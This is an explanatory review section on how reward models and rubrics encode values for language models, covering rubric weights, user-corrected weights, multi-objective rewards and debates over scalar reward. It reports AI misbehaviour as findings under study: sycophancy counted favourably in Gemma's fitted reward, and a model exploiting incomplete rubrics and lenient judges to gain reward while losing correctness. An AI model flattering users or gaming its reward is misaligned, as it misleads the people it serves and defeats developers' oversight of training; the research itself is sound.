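For the sycophancy item, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and measures how far the original response had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. All three models were given the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS.

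Gaebler and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. They also penalised moving away from the user's opinion, to avoid rewarding contrariness. They then used the new reward to select responses to about 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, and fine-tuned each model on them. To test the result, they asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for written arguments, which the training data didn't include. Some of the gap remained at the strongest penalty.

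Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy may be unreliable. It describes the effect of more sycophancy with the other 88 scores held fixed, and Gaebler and colleagues estimated all 89 weights from about 800 rankings. If the items overlap, the weight's sign may mean as little as ArmoRM's large weight on code complexity did. Refitting the weights on random subsets of the rankings would show whether the sign is stable.

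Other edits mostly had the intended effect too. Rewarding conservative arguments over liberal ones changed the models' political lean and barely changed their harmfulness. Rewarding helpfulness made the models more helpful with harmful requests, and therefore more harmful. Rewarding helpfulness also made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Explicit weights let a developer choose how to balance competing goals, but the goals still compete.

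A list of items can also limit what a reward model learns from biased data. One rubric item measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, but not which gender benefits, so its weight can't directly favour stereotypes. Gaebler and colleagues changed preference labels on job recommendations to favour stereotypical choices. Language models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. However, the comparison was uneven because the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned only on 400 hiring comparisons, whereas the rubric's weights came from 200 of those comparisons and 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks.

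In all of these experiments, a language model computed the item scores by reading text. The results show that a developer can build a useful target as a fixed sum of these scores, but not that ordinary reward models compute such a sum internally.

#### Editing the weights in words

The people whose preferences a model learns could also correct the weights. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each of two options, then condense them into named dimensions such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". They found a direction for each dimension in the space of a text-embedding model.

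In two experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas and 449 made 20 choices each between films. After every choice, some participants saw statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity" and could correct them. One group could only keep or remove a statement, while another could pick a different level on a five-step scale. The corrections don't replace the weights θ that the choices suggest. Instead, the method minimises

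prediction loss + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²,

where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the person's corrections, μ sets how much those corrections count, and λ keeps the weights small. The table shows the gain in accuracy on choices left out of the fit, in percentage points.

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding corrections (keep or remove) | +4.5 | −0.7 |
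| Adding corrections (five levels) | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions predicted choices about as well as the same number of principal components, or better, so making them readable reduced accuracy little or not at all. The gains from corrections are less certain, because they come from values of μ and λ that Wojtowicz and colleagues chose by cross-validation after the experiment. With the values they used during the experiment, the gains on dilemmas were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the second was not statistically significant.

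In every condition, participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections, even for films with keep-or-remove corrections, where accuracy didn't improve. A person's approval of a list of weights is therefore weak evidence that the list predicts what they choose. But people may have been describing how they would *like* to choose, in which case a developer has to decide whether to follow the description or the choices.

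Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, clarity and depth. These captured 6% of the variance between responses, compared with 15 to 17% in the other domains. The low coverage matters only if the remaining variance is related to preference, and nobody has yet tested these dimensions on people's choices.

### If the weights depend on the prompt or the person

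If the weights change, a developer needs both the weights and a rule for when each set applies. ArmoRM's gating network learns such a rule from preference pairs, but people's choices may be a poor guide to which weights should apply. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a tutoring assistant that should put learning ahead of doing what the student asks. A student the night before a deadline may well prefer a finished essay, so a rule learned from students' choices would probably put the request ahead of learning.

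Personal weights also raise the question of which ones a person should control. It seems reasonable to let users decide how much brevity or warmth matters in the answers they read, but much less reasonable to let them decide how much harm to other people matters. Even if comparisons between responses showed each user's weights perfectly, they wouldn't show which weights users should control.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general assistant, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate them. People could then give reasons for a weight instead of only revealing it through their choices. They would still disagree, and someone would have to decide who takes part and what happens when negotiations fail.

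### If the list leaves something out

One way to let the criteria vary is to write a separate list for every prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each response against the criteria for its question, and the reward was the share of the criteria's total weight that the response earned.

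The judge was part of the problem. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a better judge didn't make up for criteria missing from the list. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred its response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

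Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding something. Listing facts that a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them. This method can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, and the paper's test wouldn't detect that one was missing, because it compares the training judge with a stronger judge that scores the same criteria.

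Even a listed quality with a positive weight can get worse. Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step worsens a quality if its covariance with the combined score is negative, the same relation that produces bias substitution. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1, and that across the model's responses accuracy has a variance of 0.1, brevity has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.2. The covariance of accuracy with the combined score is then 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so a small training step makes the model less accurate.

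Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining accuracy, conciseness and clarity on math problems. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, eight of them improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. In Qwen3 1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this effect. They also tested a method that raises a quality's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls too low. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, final accuracy was 43.5% with this method and 35.8% with the plain sum. The same list of weights can thus have different effects in different models, so a developer has to measure the trained model to know what the weights did.

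Interactions between qualities can also hide a failure. A developer might lower the weight on hedging because answers to simple questions contain too much of it. If hedging is valuable in medical answers and the test set contains few medical questions, the average result will improve while the medical answers get worse. The developer couldn't see this from the edited list and would have to break the results down by kind of question.

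### Whether values have to become one number

The practical case for a single score is that training has to make some responses more likely than others, and a model can give only one response at a time. If one draft is more accurate and another is kinder, sending either one means choosing between accuracy and kindness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that, in general, no single model maximises several rewards at once, and that the usual solution is to maximise a weighted sum of them. For example, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the training of Kimi k1.5 combined rewards for verifiably correct answers, learned reward models and a weighted reward based on length.

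There is also a theoretical case for specifying values as a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their preference for single rewards over methods that keep several objectives separate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions goals must meet for Sutton's claim to hold.

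Some of the counterexamples matter little for chatbots. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current state can't express certain tasks. A reward model takes the whole conversation as input, so its score can depend on whether a response keeps an earlier promise.

Incommensurable values are a more serious difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better. If the options were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country should make moving the better option, but for many people it wouldn't. No single score can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions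 in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide.

The need to choose a response doesn't justify recording only a single score. Suppose one draft rates 9 for safety and 1 for usefulness, another rates 5 for both, and the two qualities have equal weight. Both drafts average 5, so someone who has only the averages can't tell them apart. Keeping the separate ratings lets people change the weights later or require a minimum for each quality. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. With a minimum of 4 for usefulness, the first draft fails however safe it is. Choosing the minimum is also a value judgment, but other people can see it and object.

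An overall verdict can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the damage from their incomplete lists by asking judges for overall verdicts. This is a good reason to use separate ratings to set the target and overall verdicts to check whether the list has missed something. Neither method resolves a conflict between incommensurable values, but an assistant can often describe both options and leave the choice to the user.

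### Represented preferences and good values

How a model represents preference is a factual question, largely independent of the normative question of whether preferences are the right target. Value monists hold that everything good is good because of one thing, such as happiness, while pluralists hold that there are several such things. A monist could accept that a model needs hundreds of features to estimate how much happiness a response will cause, and a pluralist could accept that a reward model reduces everything to one number but consider that a fault.

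Critics argue that preferences leave out too much to be a good target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference ranks one option above another without including the reasons. If the annotator who chose the long answer about Mars missed the mistake about Phobos, the choice was probably an error by the annotator's own standards, and a model that predicts that choice perfectly has learned the error.

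One proposal is to specify values using only the preferences people would have if they were informed and thinking clearly. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that deciding which preferences are distorted, for example by addiction, requires judgments about human flourishing that the preferences don't contain.

Preferences still have an advantage as a target because they come from people who use the system, while a developer's theory of what is good for those people might not. Any alternative standard also needs somebody's approval, which looks like another preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would distinguish approval from preference, because judging whether a response meets an agreed standard is different from saying which response one prefers overall. For example, a teacher can judge that an essay deserves a high mark without enjoying it.

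No study of activations can settle this dispute, because the standard for judging them comes from outside the model. A preference probe that predicted people's choices perfectly would predict when they choose flattery, but its accuracy wouldn't show whether an assistant should flatter them. Replacing the annotators' labels with experts' labels changes the standard, but choosing the experts is also a value judgment. Steering can show that a direction controls behaviour, but not which way a developer should steer.

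For example, sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's fitted reward, meaning it counted in a response's favour. This was an error only because the constitution discourages sycophancy. A company that wanted a companion who always agrees would have considered the same weight a success.
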